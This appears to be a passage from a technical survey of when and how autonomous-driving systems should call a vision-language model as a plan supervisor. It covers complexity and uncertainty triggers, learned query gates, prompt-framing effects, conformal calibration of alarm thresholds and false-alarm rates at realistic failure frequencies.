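Calling the model according to scene complexity saved computation in VLMPlanner, a 2025 system that combines a motion planner with a vision-language model, but didn't improve the driving. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system used a model to judge scenes as simple or complex and set the calling rate accordingly. None of the hand-written or learned criteria, tested under several settings, scored higher than calling the model at every frame. The best compromise was a learned complexity gate, which ran much faster and scored slightly lower.

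A complexity gate can also miss the complex scenes it is meant to detect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a gate called the Arbiter in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, a separate study from *VLM-CASE*. The Arbiter works inside a vision-language planner that can either name an action directly, such as "decelerate", or reason in writing first. It is a small network that uses features from four layers of the planner's image encoder to estimate the probability that the scene is complex. If that probability is 0.7 or higher, the planner reasons in writing.

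In training, a scene is labelled complex if it has features such as traffic lights, darkness, bad weather or roadworks, if several road users are close by, or if a conflict calls for more than cruising. Training penalises the Arbiter for giving a complex scene a low score, and the penalty is larger if the fast mode chose the wrong action.

The Arbiter missed 6.65% of the complex scenes in a test set of 574. On six sets of unusual scenes from other sources, it missed 25.10% on average, including 33.76% in rain or snow and 38.62% where the right action depended on a traffic sign. Yang and colleagues note that these signs are often small or at the edge of the image. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 cut the misses on the main test set to 3.42% but raised the average response time from 430 to 471 milliseconds, though this was not a closed-loop test.

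Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-VLA*, argue that complexity and urgency are separate properties. A complicated junction may need careful analysis while nothing threatens the car. A sudden cut-in on a simple road needs little analysis but a fast response. Their driving model therefore classifies each scene twice. Complexity covers road layout, traffic rules and visibility, and risk covers relative motion and how soon a conflict could occur. The model then picks one of three modes:

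| Scene | Mode | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, low risk | Trajectory without written reasoning | 1.5 s |
| Complex, low risk | Full written reasoning | 3.5 s |
| High risk, simple or complex | Short reasoning about the main hazard and the immediate response | 2.0 s |

By this logic, a model should reason less during a cut-in, whereas the label-triggered design uses the "cut-in" label to call for a second opinion. Even the short mode would be too slow for the tight cut-in in the previous section, where the time to collision had already fallen to 1 second when the label appeared.

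The split also can't serve as a low-compute trigger, because the large model does the classifying and so must already be running. It is still unknown whether the split improves driving, since Chen and colleagues measured the effects of their reward terms and of one training stage, but not the effect of removing risk from the classification.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Many planners produce several candidate trajectories and a probability for each. Software could call the language model when two very different candidates have nearly equal probabilities, which indicates uncertainty. FASIONAD, a 2024 system, calls its slow model when the planner's predicted waypoints are uncertain. Ang and colleagues caution that such uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in rare, interactive traffic. This kind of trigger also misses confident errors, such as when a planner gives a high probability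 to a trajectory that runs into a stopped lorry.

When Ang and colleagues added a confidence signal to the learned gate in their system, the driving score rose only from 67.28 to 67.33, and the gate called the model slightly more often. They suggest that the probabilities gave the gate little new information because the planner had already used them to combine its candidates. A confidence signal may help more in planners that don't do this.

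Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several planners and see how much they disagree. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) write in *RoG-DAgger* that ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method, does this to detect novel situations and uses another network to predict risk. They warn that both estimates may fail in dangerous situations missing from the training data.

A trigger based on how unfamiliar a scene is needs no planner. Software converts each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures its distance from embeddings of ordinary driving. AESOP's lightweight detector works this way. The method could flag a truck carrying traffic lights, which no track-based label can do. But in the experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, an image-based measure of unusualness found only about half the anomalies, and it would not flag an ordinary cut-in, because the training data contains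 many of them. An unfamiliarity trigger and a cut-in label therefore cover different failures, and a car could run both.

### When a checker rejects the plan

Another option is to call the model only after a simple checker has rejected the planner's trajectory, as *AutoAgent0* does when no plan passes its rules. This trigger depends on what the car is about to do, so a fast but uneventful stretch of motorway causes no calls. The model then helps decide what to do about a plan already in doubt, rather than looking for errors in plans that seemed fine.

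Zhong and colleagues compared how early four triggers would come on in the same simulated drives in CARLA. They wanted to collect training data by letting an expert program take over from a driving model, so no language model supervised the driving. In this comparison, the software only recorded when each trigger would first have come on, and none of them intervened.

One trigger compared the driving model's steering with the expert's. Another fired when the expert had been braking for half a second and the driving model had not. The third fired when the time to collision fell below 1 second, assuming everyone kept their speed and heading.

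Zhong and colleagues designed the fourth trigger. When the expert program predicts a collision and signals for emergency braking, software simulates the braking for up to 2 seconds, assuming that other road users carry on as before. If braking avoids the collision, the trigger stays off. If it doesn't, the trigger comes on when the collision is less than 1 second away. When the collision is 1 to 1.5 seconds away, the trigger comes on only if the software finds a workable evasive manoeuvre in two of four consecutive frames.

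| Trigger | First on in the last 2 s before a collision | First on earlier | Never on | On in a collision-free episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from expert | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Expert brakes, model doesn't | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Time to collision below 1 s | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking no longer enough | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

There were 276 episodes that ended in a collision and 699 that didn't. The braking test triggered in 29% of the collision-free episodes, against 60% to 94% for the other tests, but it missed 56 collisions. Many of these were scrapes against objects such as open car doors, which stuck out beyond the simulator's outline of the vehicle. Others involved a vehicle ahead that a different part of the expert program handled. Zhong and colleagues left out 58 episodes in which the car hit something that the expert didn't represent or that stayed out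 of view, though a supervisor in a real car would have to deal with those too.

The "first on earlier" column is hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues count these activations as errors because they wanted the driving model to get close to trouble before the expert stepped in. A slow language model would need the earlier warning. But some early activations may have concerned another vehicle long before the crash, and the count doesn't separate these from useful warnings.

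When the braking test triggered in the last 2 seconds, it left a median of 0.72 seconds before impact, compared with 0.95 for the simple time-to-collision rule and 1.62 for the steering comparison. In a further experiment, the expert actually took over in cases where the software had found a workable manoeuvre. The car then hit the road user in question in 11.1% of cases, and a 0.3-second delay raised this to 28.0%. A trigger this precise suits a fast fallback. A language model that needs a second or more would have to start from a looser test, which would produce more of the needless calls shown in the last column.

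### Finding the routes where language helps

All the triggers so far estimate whether something is wrong, unusual or difficult, but not whether the language model would help. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *BLUE*. They used SimLingo, which can either write out its reasoning before it acts or act at once. They ran it both ways, several times each, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA tests in which each route contains one hazard, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing.

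Ling and colleagues counted language as helpful on a route if it raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and harmful if it lowered the rate by more than that. Language helped on 14.5% of routes, hurt on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. These shares are rough. The researchers also classified the routes with a statistical test and got similar figures, but they set its significance level at 15%, which could put up to 15% of routes in each group by chance.

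They could also predict where language helps, which is stronger evidence. They repeated the comparison on about 400 separate training routes, with five runs per mode, and marked the routes where language had a clear advantage. On those routes, they overlaid the paths from both modes on a grid to find where speed, acceleration, heading or rule violations differed most. They used the frames recorded there as examples of moments that need language. They then trained a small network to recognise such moments from SimLingo's internal state just before the model would start to write.

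Ling and colleagues compared this gate with simpler ones on Bench2Drive:

| When the model uses language | Share of frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 67.3% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 20% | 70.0% |
| At random | 50% | 71.0% |
| Above a speed threshold | 30% | 71.8% |
| Above a lower speed threshold | 56% | 71.0% |
| Above an acceleration threshold | 49% | 70.1% |
| Above a steering threshold | 8% | 70.7% |
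| In scenes classed as complex | 17% | 71.4% |
| When the learned gate comes on | 21% | 76.2% |

The speed gate is the closest published test of a "high speed" trigger, although it switches on the driver's own reasoning rather than a second opinion. It did little better than random calls. The complexity gate did no better than the speed gate, even though it used the same kind of network as the learned gate. The complexity and learned gates differed only in their training labels. Ling and colleagues trained the complexity gate to recognise complicated routes rather than routes where language had helped.

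Calling the language model helps only when the planner goes wrong and the model does better, which isn't true of every difficult scene. The planner may handle a busy junction well on its own, in which case a call can only waste time or introduce an error. If both the planner and the model fail there, the call achieves nothing. In the formula from the first section, a trigger that selects difficult scenes may therefore raise coverage while lowering the share of failures that the model catches.

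Where language helps also depends on the model. Ling and colleagues repeated the study with CriticVLA, which drafts a trajectory, criticises it in language and revises it. This is closer to a supervisor, although CriticVLA judges its own draft rather than a separate planner's output. Language helped on 19.5% of routes and hurt on 28.2%, and the affected scene types were partly different. A gate trained for CriticVLA raised its success rate from 73.3% to 76.0%. With that gate, SimLingo reached 71.6%, about the same as with the speed threshold. A list of scene labels that works for one language model may therefore stop working after an upgrade.

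The same method could produce a gate for a supervisor. Engineers would run each training scene many times, with and without the supervisor, and mark where it improved the outcome. Ling and colleagues' runs for 400 routes took about 1,200 hours on A100 graphics processors, so repeating them for each new model is feasible in simulation. Planner failures are much rarer on real roads, so the comparison would take far more driving there.

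### Query, cache or drop

Ang and colleagues built their gate for AsyncDriver, a planner that combines GameFormer with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The language model produces a list of numbers that GameFormer takes into account when computing its trajectory, so its output is advice rather than a verdict. The original AsyncDriver performs best when it calls the language model at every frame, ten times per simulated second.

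ASSCG, the Adaptive Slow-System Control Gate, chooses one of three actions at each frame:

- **Query** calls the language model and stores the new guidance.
- **Cache** uses the stored guidance again.
- **Drop** replaces the guidance with zeros for that frame, so the planner works alone.

The system always queries the model on the first frame of a drive. After that, a gate decides whether to query from a summary of the current scene, how similar that summary is to the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, turns these inputs into a probability for each action.

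Ang and colleagues trained the gate in two stages, keeping the planner and the language model unchanged. They first took 60 scenes of each of nuPlan's 14 types and ran each scene under eight fixed schedules: a call every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 frames, or no calls. The gate learned to imitate the schedule that scored best in each scene. These schedules are crude, because the best moments to call rarely fall at even intervals. In the second stage, the gate tried varied sequences of actions and learned from the results through reinforcement learning. The reward was based on nuPlan's driving score, minus a small penalty for each query. Imitation alone scored 66.21 out of 100 on the test scenes, and the second stage raised this to 67.28.

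In one drive on a straight road, AsyncDriver had a collision when it called the model at every frame, but avoided it when the gate limited the calls to frames 0, 22 and 89. Ang and colleagues found that new calls in the first 25 frames would have changed almost nothing, and that the model's guidance between frames 25 and 40 made the driving worse.

### The best schedule for each scene type

Ang and colleagues also ran the fixed schedules on Hard20, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, and recorded which schedule scored best for each scene type. This comes close to testing label triggers, since it compares how often to call the model once the label is known.

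| Scenario type | Score, call every frame | Best fixed schedule | Its score | Learned gate: average frames between calls | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind long vehicle | 83.53 | Every frame | 83.53 | 3.3 | 83.40 |
| Changing lane | 67.24 | Every 10th | 69.57 | 3.1 | 72.00 |
| Following lane with lead | 83.14 | Every 5th | 83.66 | 15.0 | 84.50 |
| High lateral acceleration | 62.89 | Never | 63.02 | 6.6 | 63.25 |
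| High magnitude speed | 83.28 | Every 3rd | 83.77 | 29.3 | 84.11 |
| Low magnitude speed | 49.26 | Every 10th | 50.00 | 3.2 | 50.02 |
| Near multiple vehicles | 5.94 | Every 5th | 6.27 | 9.2 | 6.15 |
| Starting left turn | 62.53 | Every 10th | 62.55 | 4.5 | 62.45 |
| Starting right turn | 65.96 | Every frame | 66.12 | 7.9 | 66.02 |
| Starting straight at traffic lights | 64.86 | Every 50th | 70.99 | 3.3 | 73.00 |
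| Stationary in traffic | 84.88 | Every 10th | 84.90 | 26.8 | 84.91 |
| Stopping with lead | 96.62 | Every 10th | 97.30 | 4.2 | 97.24 |
| Traversing pickup/dropoff | 49.60 | Every 10th | 55.37 | 4.4 | 60.07 |
| Waiting for pedestrian | 54.35 | Every 20th | 55.02 | 4.7 | 55.00 |

The best schedule for calling the model varies widely between scene labels, and a label's name is a poor guide to it. High-speed scenes did best with a call every third frame (0.3 seconds), lane changes with a call every tenth frame (1 second), and high lateral acceleration with no calls, even though hard cornering sounds as risky as the other two.

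However, these schedules should not be used in a car. Ang and colleagues picked them on the same test scenes that supplied the scores, so some came out best by luck. Many margins are tiny. For high lateral acceleration, "never" beat "every frame" by 0.13 points, which is less than the 0.16-point difference between two reported scores for the same every-frame policy on right turns. The meaning of "never" is also unclear. It scores 63.02 on high lateral acceleration, but GameFormer without a language model scores 49.03. Ang and colleagues probably switched off the guidance in a planner that had been retrained to work with it, but they don't explain the difference.

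The learned gate often did the opposite of the best fixed schedule. It called the model about every 29 frames at high speed and every 3 frames during lane changes, and scored higher than the schedule in both. So the best fixed interval for a label doesn't show how often the model is needed in such scenes. A few well-timed calls can be as useful as many evenly spaced ones, and during a lane change the model may be needed in short bursts.

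The table also allows a rough estimate of how much scene labels could help. If software looked up each scene's type and used the best schedule for it, the plain average over the 14 types would be about 66.6, compared with 65.3 for calling the model at every frame and 67.3 for the learned gate. Labels would thus achieve roughly two thirds of the gate's gain over calling at every frame, but only with schedules chosen in hindsight. Most of that gain comes from lane changes, traffic lights and pickup areas.

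### Controls and late answers

A gate that makes fewer calls could score higher just because the model's guidance is often harmful. Ang and colleagues ran several controls on Hard20 to test this:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Call at every frame | 65.00 |
| Never use the model | 62.05 |
| Call once, then reuse the guidance | 63.71 |
| Call every 5th frame | 64.27 |
| Random actions in the gate's proportions | 62.79 |
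| Learned gate without the drop action | 66.71 |
| Learned gate | 67.28 |

The random control used query, cache and drop about as often as the gate but at arbitrary moments, and it scored barely higher than the planner alone. The improvement therefore came from timing, not from making fewer calls. Drop contributed 0.57 points, and the gate used it in 12% of frames and at least once in 45% of drives. The equivalent for a supervisor would be to ignore the model's verdict in situations where the model is known to be unreliable.

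The gate also outscored constant calling on a larger nuPlan set, 77.78 to 75.41. However, it is sensitive to the penalty for each call. When Ang and colleagues doubled that penalty, the average gap between calls grew from 5.3 to 8.3 frames and the score fell to 65.61, close to that of constant calling.

On average, the gate cut computing time from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds per frame on a single A30 graphics card. A policy that called the model every fifth frame took the same time but scored 3 points lower. A simulated frame lasts only 0.1 seconds, so neither system ran in real time on this hardware, and the average is a poor guide to computing time during a call.

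Ang and colleagues therefore also tested the system with the guidance from every query delayed by three frames. The score fell from 67.28 to 66.76, which was still higher than the score from calling the model constantly with no delay. They chose three frames, or 0.3 seconds of simulated time, because the slow part of the system takes about three times as long as the fast part. A query took up to 0.82 seconds on their hardware, so in a moving car the guidance could arrive about eight frames late.

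## How often the model's verdict is right

Once a trigger has called the language model, the usefulness of the verdict depends on how often the model flags planner failures and how often it rejects harmless plans. In published tests, both rates vary widely with the model's input, the wording of the question and the threshold for raising an alarm.

### What goes in and what comes back

A text summary is the simplest input. *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) builds one from lane outlines, movement between video frames, the distance to each detected object and a general description of the video. A language model reads the summary and returns a yes-or-no risk verdict for each object, with an explanation, keywords and the object's position in the image. A lookup table turns the keywords into advice, so "cut-in" becomes "slow down". The model can't correct for a road user that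 the earlier software missed, which is the same weakness Elhafsi and colleagues found with scene descriptions.

A camera image avoids that problem but doesn't show the planned trajectory. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore draw the trajectory on the image, with a yellow point for every half second of travel, and ask the model whether it is safe or unsafe. Without the trajectory, the model can report a risk in the scene even when the planner has already produced the cautious plan that the risk calls for.

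The model can also be given the planned trajectory as numbers. *Drive the Thoughts* tested whether models could tell if a plan matched a written explanation. It first gave them the trajectory's positions and speeds relative to the car's initial heading, which makes a car following a bend look as if it were swerving. It then added each point's distance from the centre of the lane. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when given these distances, while Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger commercial model, scored 0.61 without them. A supervisor that judges safety would face the same difficulty with bends.

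The model's output can be a binary verdict, a score or a reason. Software can act on a binary verdict directly, but the verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) has a model work through fixed reasoning steps, including a check for a blocked view, and then return a safety score between 0 and 1. It uses these scores offline to label training data.

A written reason helps engineers investigate a verdict later, but it may describe things that never happened. *VLADriveBench* (2026) measured how often driving models invented objects or actions in their reasoning. When a stopped car stood nearby without blocking the way, one Alpamayo model did so in up to 40% of cases, for example by stating that a white sedan was overtaking in the left lane. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), models also described actual collisions as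 near-misses.

### How the label can steer the answer

A prompt might read, "A car is cutting in. Is the planned trajectory safe?" A correct label directs the model to the relevant vehicle, but a false one puts a false premise in the question, and the model may look for evidence to support it. No published study appears to have compared a driving supervisor's verdicts with and without the label, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

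Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested this with everyday photographs. In one example, the picture shows a newspaper but no magazine. They asked ten models four kinds of question and ran five of the models a second time with written reasoning switched on. The averages cover all 15 runs:

| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
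| Where is the (absent, unrelated) object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | 43.5% |

The last question presupposes that there is a magazine, and the models usually described its location. In the five models tested with and without reasoning, average accuracy on that question fell from 60.9% without reasoning to 40.2% with it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which Marques and colleagues used as a driving monitor, it fell from 58.1% to 40.3%.

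A car drifting within its own lane resembles a car cutting in. A model called when a cut-in label appears would often be given a false premise, because about four out of five cut-ins that the rules of Wu and colleagues flagged in city traffic weren't real.

Text-only models show a similar effect. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about law, finance and medicine. Accuracy was 55% to 62% with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the correct option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. If the same holds in driving, a test that uses only correctly labelled scenes will overstate how well the supervisor performs on the road.

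The wording of a question affects how often the model is right, even without a false premise. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open-weight models on yes-or-no questions about driving images. At junctions, Moondream, the model with the strongest tendency to say yes, was right on 85.0% of questions whose answer was yes and 45.5% of those whose answer was no. SmolVLM tended to say no in bad-weather scenes, where it was right on 43.8% of the yes questions and 85.8% of the no questions. A model that tends to say yes will approve too many plans when asked "Is this plan safe?" and reject too many when asked "Is this plan unsafe?"

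Negated questions were even harder. In the weather scenes, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on them, where guessing would give about 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%, but only 56.8% on a second set of images. Some models also gave confident driving advice when Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one.

Some evidence supports naming the hazard in the prompt. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports that prompts for specific categories of hazard caused fewer false alarms in driving scenes than one broad "hazard" prompt. Models also differ in how much weight they give to text when it conflicts with the image. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that ten vision-language models gave text too much weight, while *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that many models favour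 the image.

Engineers could keep a wrong label from swaying the verdict by using the label to trigger the call but leaving it out of the prompt. To test whether the label helps, they could have the model judge each recorded plan with no label, with a correct label and with a false one. If a false "cut-in" label changes many verdicts from safe to unsafe, the supervisor is partly repeating the label software's mistake.

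### Same scene, different severity

Replacing the model can change the verdict even if the prompt and scene stay the same. Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance*, using 16 real city scenes with pedestrians close to the car. Software converted each seven-second scene into one snapshot per second, which listed the car's speed, steering and braking, detected objects and their distances, road type and weather.

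GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o received the same prompt and text data, and GPT-4o also received camera images. They had to answer in numeric codes, including a risk level from 0 (not identified) to 6 (critical). GPT-4o assigned the highest average risk and most often chose level 4 or above, which the audit counted as high. A car set to brake at level 4 or above would therefore have braked most often with GPT-4o.

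The models mostly agreed that pedestrians were the main risk. When they chose something else, DeepSeek-Chat tended to pick a rear-end collision, GPT-4o-mini a conflict from the side, and GPT-4o heavy traffic. Carvalho and colleagues combined four kinds of disagreement into one score and found low disagreement in five scenes, moderate in six, and high in five.

The audit has no record of which answer was right, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was perceptive or overcautious. GPT-4o's extra input may also explain part of the difference. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but a threshold tuned for one model may still not suit its successor. A live supervisor would also have less information than these models did, since each scene included the three seconds after the key moment.

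### A threshold with a chosen miss rate

Marques and colleagues tried to make the threshold less arbitrary, so that the monitor would miss at most a chosen share of unsafe plans, whichever model it used. Their study is the closest published test of a language model's verdict on a planned trajectory, but the monitor judged every recorded frame instead of being triggered by a scene label, and it had no effect on the car.

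The data came from SimLingo driving in three kinds of Fail2Drive scenario: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall across the road. None was a cut-in. A plan was labelled unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The 90 drives produced 40,455 frames, and 15,321 of them, all from separate scenarios, were kept for testing. Of these, 2,489 were labelled unsafe and 12,832 safe.

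The two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, had no extra training for the task. Qwen flagged 4.6% of the unsafe plans, and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. Qwen called about 1% of all frames unsafe, although 16% were.

**Split conformal prediction** replaces the model's own cut-off with one based on its past errors. It works as follows.

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Marques and colleagues chose 0.1.
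2. Set aside n calibration examples with known outcomes, which played no part in training the model.
3. Give each example a score for how badly the model did. If $\hat p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label y for input x, the score of example i is

$$R_i = 1 - \hat p(Y_i \mid X_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the true label. A score near 1 means that the model was confident and wrong.

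4. Sort the scores from low to high and take as the threshold $\hat q$ the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

5. For a new plan, accept every label whose score would be no higher than $\hat q$:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat p(y \mid x) \le \hat q \,\}$$

The result can be "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the set includes "unsafe".

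The proof requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. The chance that it falls in one of the first k positions is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, however poor the model is.

But this version only limits the average error over all plans. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. Marques and colleagues therefore calibrate each label separately, so the 90% target applies to unsafe plans on their own.

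Suppose there are 19 unsafe calibration plans. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.97, the model gave that plan only a 3% probability of being unsafe. To catch plans like it, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the model's probability reaches 3%. A weak model can therefore meet the target only by raising many false alarms.

Marques and colleagues also found that the model's answer left out useful information from its internal state, so they trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability from that state. They adapted the threshold to the scene by giving more weight to calibration examples with similar internal states. They then used a separate set of examples to calculate a correction for each label, which preserves the guarantee if exchangeability holds.

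| Monitor | Qwen: unsafe plans flagged | Qwen: safe plans flagged | Cosmos: unsafe plans flagged | Cosmos: safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Model's probabilities with a cautious cut-off | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Without the classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Without adapting to the scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
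| Without separate corrections for each label | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |

The full method came close to its 90% target with both models, but it raised an alarm on about half of the safe frames. It gave both labels, "safe" and "unsafe", to 37.6% of all frames with Qwen and 33.6% with Cosmos. Marques and colleagues suggest responding differently to these ambiguous frames than to those labelled only "unsafe".

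The classifier made the biggest difference, which suggests that Qwen's internal state held much more information about danger than its answer did. The versions in the last two rows miss more unsafe plans than the target allows but raise far fewer false alarms, so a car that brakes hard at every alarm might be safer with one of them.

A simpler check might work as well. Marques and colleagues compared their monitor only with the unmodified models and with reduced versions of itself. In a separate test with replayed human traffic, the learned predictor of vehicle movement in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) detected 93% of dangerous actions, with false alarms on 10% of safe ones. A predictor that assumed every vehicle keeps its speed detected about as many, with 17% false alarms. The tests used different scenes and definitions of danger, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a language model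 that gives 50% false alarms at a similar detection rate hasn't yet been shown to add anything to a distance rule in ordinary collisions.

### Where exchangeability fails on the road

Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so thousands of them provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The test scenarios also differed from the calibration scenarios. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that both problems violate the assumption behind the guarantee. Their monitor still came out near 90% in experiments, but those covered only three kinds of scenario.

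Calibration can become unreliable in real traffic because the plans the model judges differ from those used for calibration. Snow, a new city or a software update to the planner changes which unsafe plans occur. If engineers calibrate on all frames but call the model only in "cut-in" scenes, the plans it judges are not a random sample of the kind of plans used for calibration. Once the supervisor can make the car brake, its verdicts also change the situations that follow.

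Collecting fresh examples is hard because the method needs plans whose outcomes are known. A simulator can let the car follow a bad plan until it crashes, but on the road a test driver has to intervene, and then nobody knows for certain whether the plan would have caused a crash. Calibrating for a 10% miss rate takes at least nine unsafe examples, and a 1% rate takes at least 99. With fewer, k exceeds n and the monitor has to raise an alarm on every plan.

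Even with perfect exchangeability, the 90% rate is an average over all unsafe plans. A monitor could detect every stationary wall, miss most pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, and still meet the target. Adapting the threshold to similar scenes reduces this problem, but no method can guarantee the rate for every scene from a finite set of examples without further assumptions.

### One unsafe plan in a thousand

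In the test data, about one plan in six was unsafe. A working planner fails far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of checked plans that are unsafe, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose the supervisor checks a million plans and 1,000 of them are unsafe. With the rates from the study, the alarms would be:

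| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own answer | 46 | 2,997 | 1.5% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 896 | 517,482 | 0.17% |
| Cosmos, own answer | 391 | 18,981 | 2.0% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 884 | 444,555 | 0.20% |

An alarm from the calibrated Qwen monitor raises the probability that the plan is unsafe only from 0.10% to 0.17%. The monitor raises about 580 false alarms for every failure it flags. Even if intervening prevented the harm from every flagged failure, the monitor would reduce harm overall only if a needless intervention did less than 1/580 of the harm of a planner failure. The uncalibrated Qwen monitor's alarms are right more often, but it misses 954 of the 1,000 unsafe plans.

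If the detection rate stayed the same, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 51.8% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

A good trigger could help by raising π, the share of plans that are unsafe. If one plan in 100 is unsafe in the labelled scenes, 1.7% of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms would be right, ten times the earlier share. For alarms based on Cosmos's own answers, the figure would be 17%. But a trigger only helps in this way if planners fail more often in the scenes it selects. The "high magnitude speed" label in nuPlan, for example, selected scenes that two planners handled unusually well.

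These calculations assume a constant false alarm rate, but the rate may be lower on an empty road than in Fail2Drive's staged hazards. The staged hazards are probably the better guide for a supervisor called only in risky-looking scenes. Repeated checks also complicate the calculations, because a car may check one dangerous manoeuvre many times before a crash and needs only one timely alarm.

### Checking a plan against its own explanation

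*Drive the Thoughts* tests a model that judges whether a driving model's explanation matches its trajectory, which is easier than judging whether a plan is safe. The driving model, NVIDIA's open Alpamayo 1.5, produces a trajectory and a short explanation such as "change lane left". The judge rates the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The test used 150 recorded pairs of explanations and trajectories. Scene labels did not trigger the judge, and its ratings did not affect the driving.

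People first removed the 50 pairs with unreliable explanations, most of which misdescribed the scene. In the remaining 100, nine trajectories were unsafe and 91 safe. The results below are for the version that received distances from the lane centre:

| Judge | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 | Precision | Median time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 0.28 | Not measured |
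| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 0.25 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 0.18 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.16 | 0.10 s |
| Distance rule (2 seconds ahead) | 4 | 33 | 0.11 | Not measured |

Jev is much faster than the other models because it returns a probability for each possible score and writes no text.

All four judges flagged the same number of unsafe plans, and the stronger ones mainly raised fewer false alarms. A better judge could hardly improve on this. Human annotators found that seven of the nine unsafe plans contradicted their explanations, but so did 19 safe ones, so flagging every contradiction would give a precision of 0.27. The other two unsafe plans did exactly what their explanations described.

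The results would be worse in a car. The 50 pairs that people removed included another eight unsafe trajectories, almost as many as the nine kept in the test, and a live system would need software to do that sorting. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, instead of nine in 100, about 0.4% of the best judge's alarms would be correct. The detection rate is also very uncertain. It is based on seven successes out of nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the same version flagged seven to ten, depending on the judge.

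Stricter alarm rules reduce false alarms but miss more mismatches. When only the lowest score triggered an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms were for real mismatches, but the judges found only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Requiring two consecutive alarms raised the precision of Qwen3.5-4B on mismatches from 0.58 to 0.88 and lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Consecutive plans are only 0.1 seconds apart, but each Qwen verdict took half a minute, so a car would need a much faster judge to use this rule.

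### Newer and fine-tuned models

Most of the poor results above come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no driving-specific training. Stronger models would probably do better, and some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 5.5 raised 18 false alarms, compared with 32 for Qwen3.5-4B. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, larger models within each family did better on questions that named a wrong option. Deng and colleagues found that larger models relied slightly less on misleading text, and that training on examples with altered text reduced this reliance further.

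Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can also help. *SafeVL* (2025), from NVIDIA's research group, classifies video as safe or unsafe. Collisions are rare in driving data, so its developers created more by changing what vehicles do in recorded scenes, for example by making one accelerate or change lane. *SafeVL* learned to describe each scene, find the key objects, predict how they and the car will move, and then assess safety.

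SafeVL reached 76% accuracy on Nexar, a set of real collision videos that it hadn't trained on. Its developers describe this as a 20% improvement over existing models. When they used SafeVL to filter the trajectories of UniAD, an end-to-end planner, collision rates in a closed-loop test fell by 8%. In that role, SafeVL was closer to a supervisor than most of the systems above, though it wasn't triggered by scene labels.

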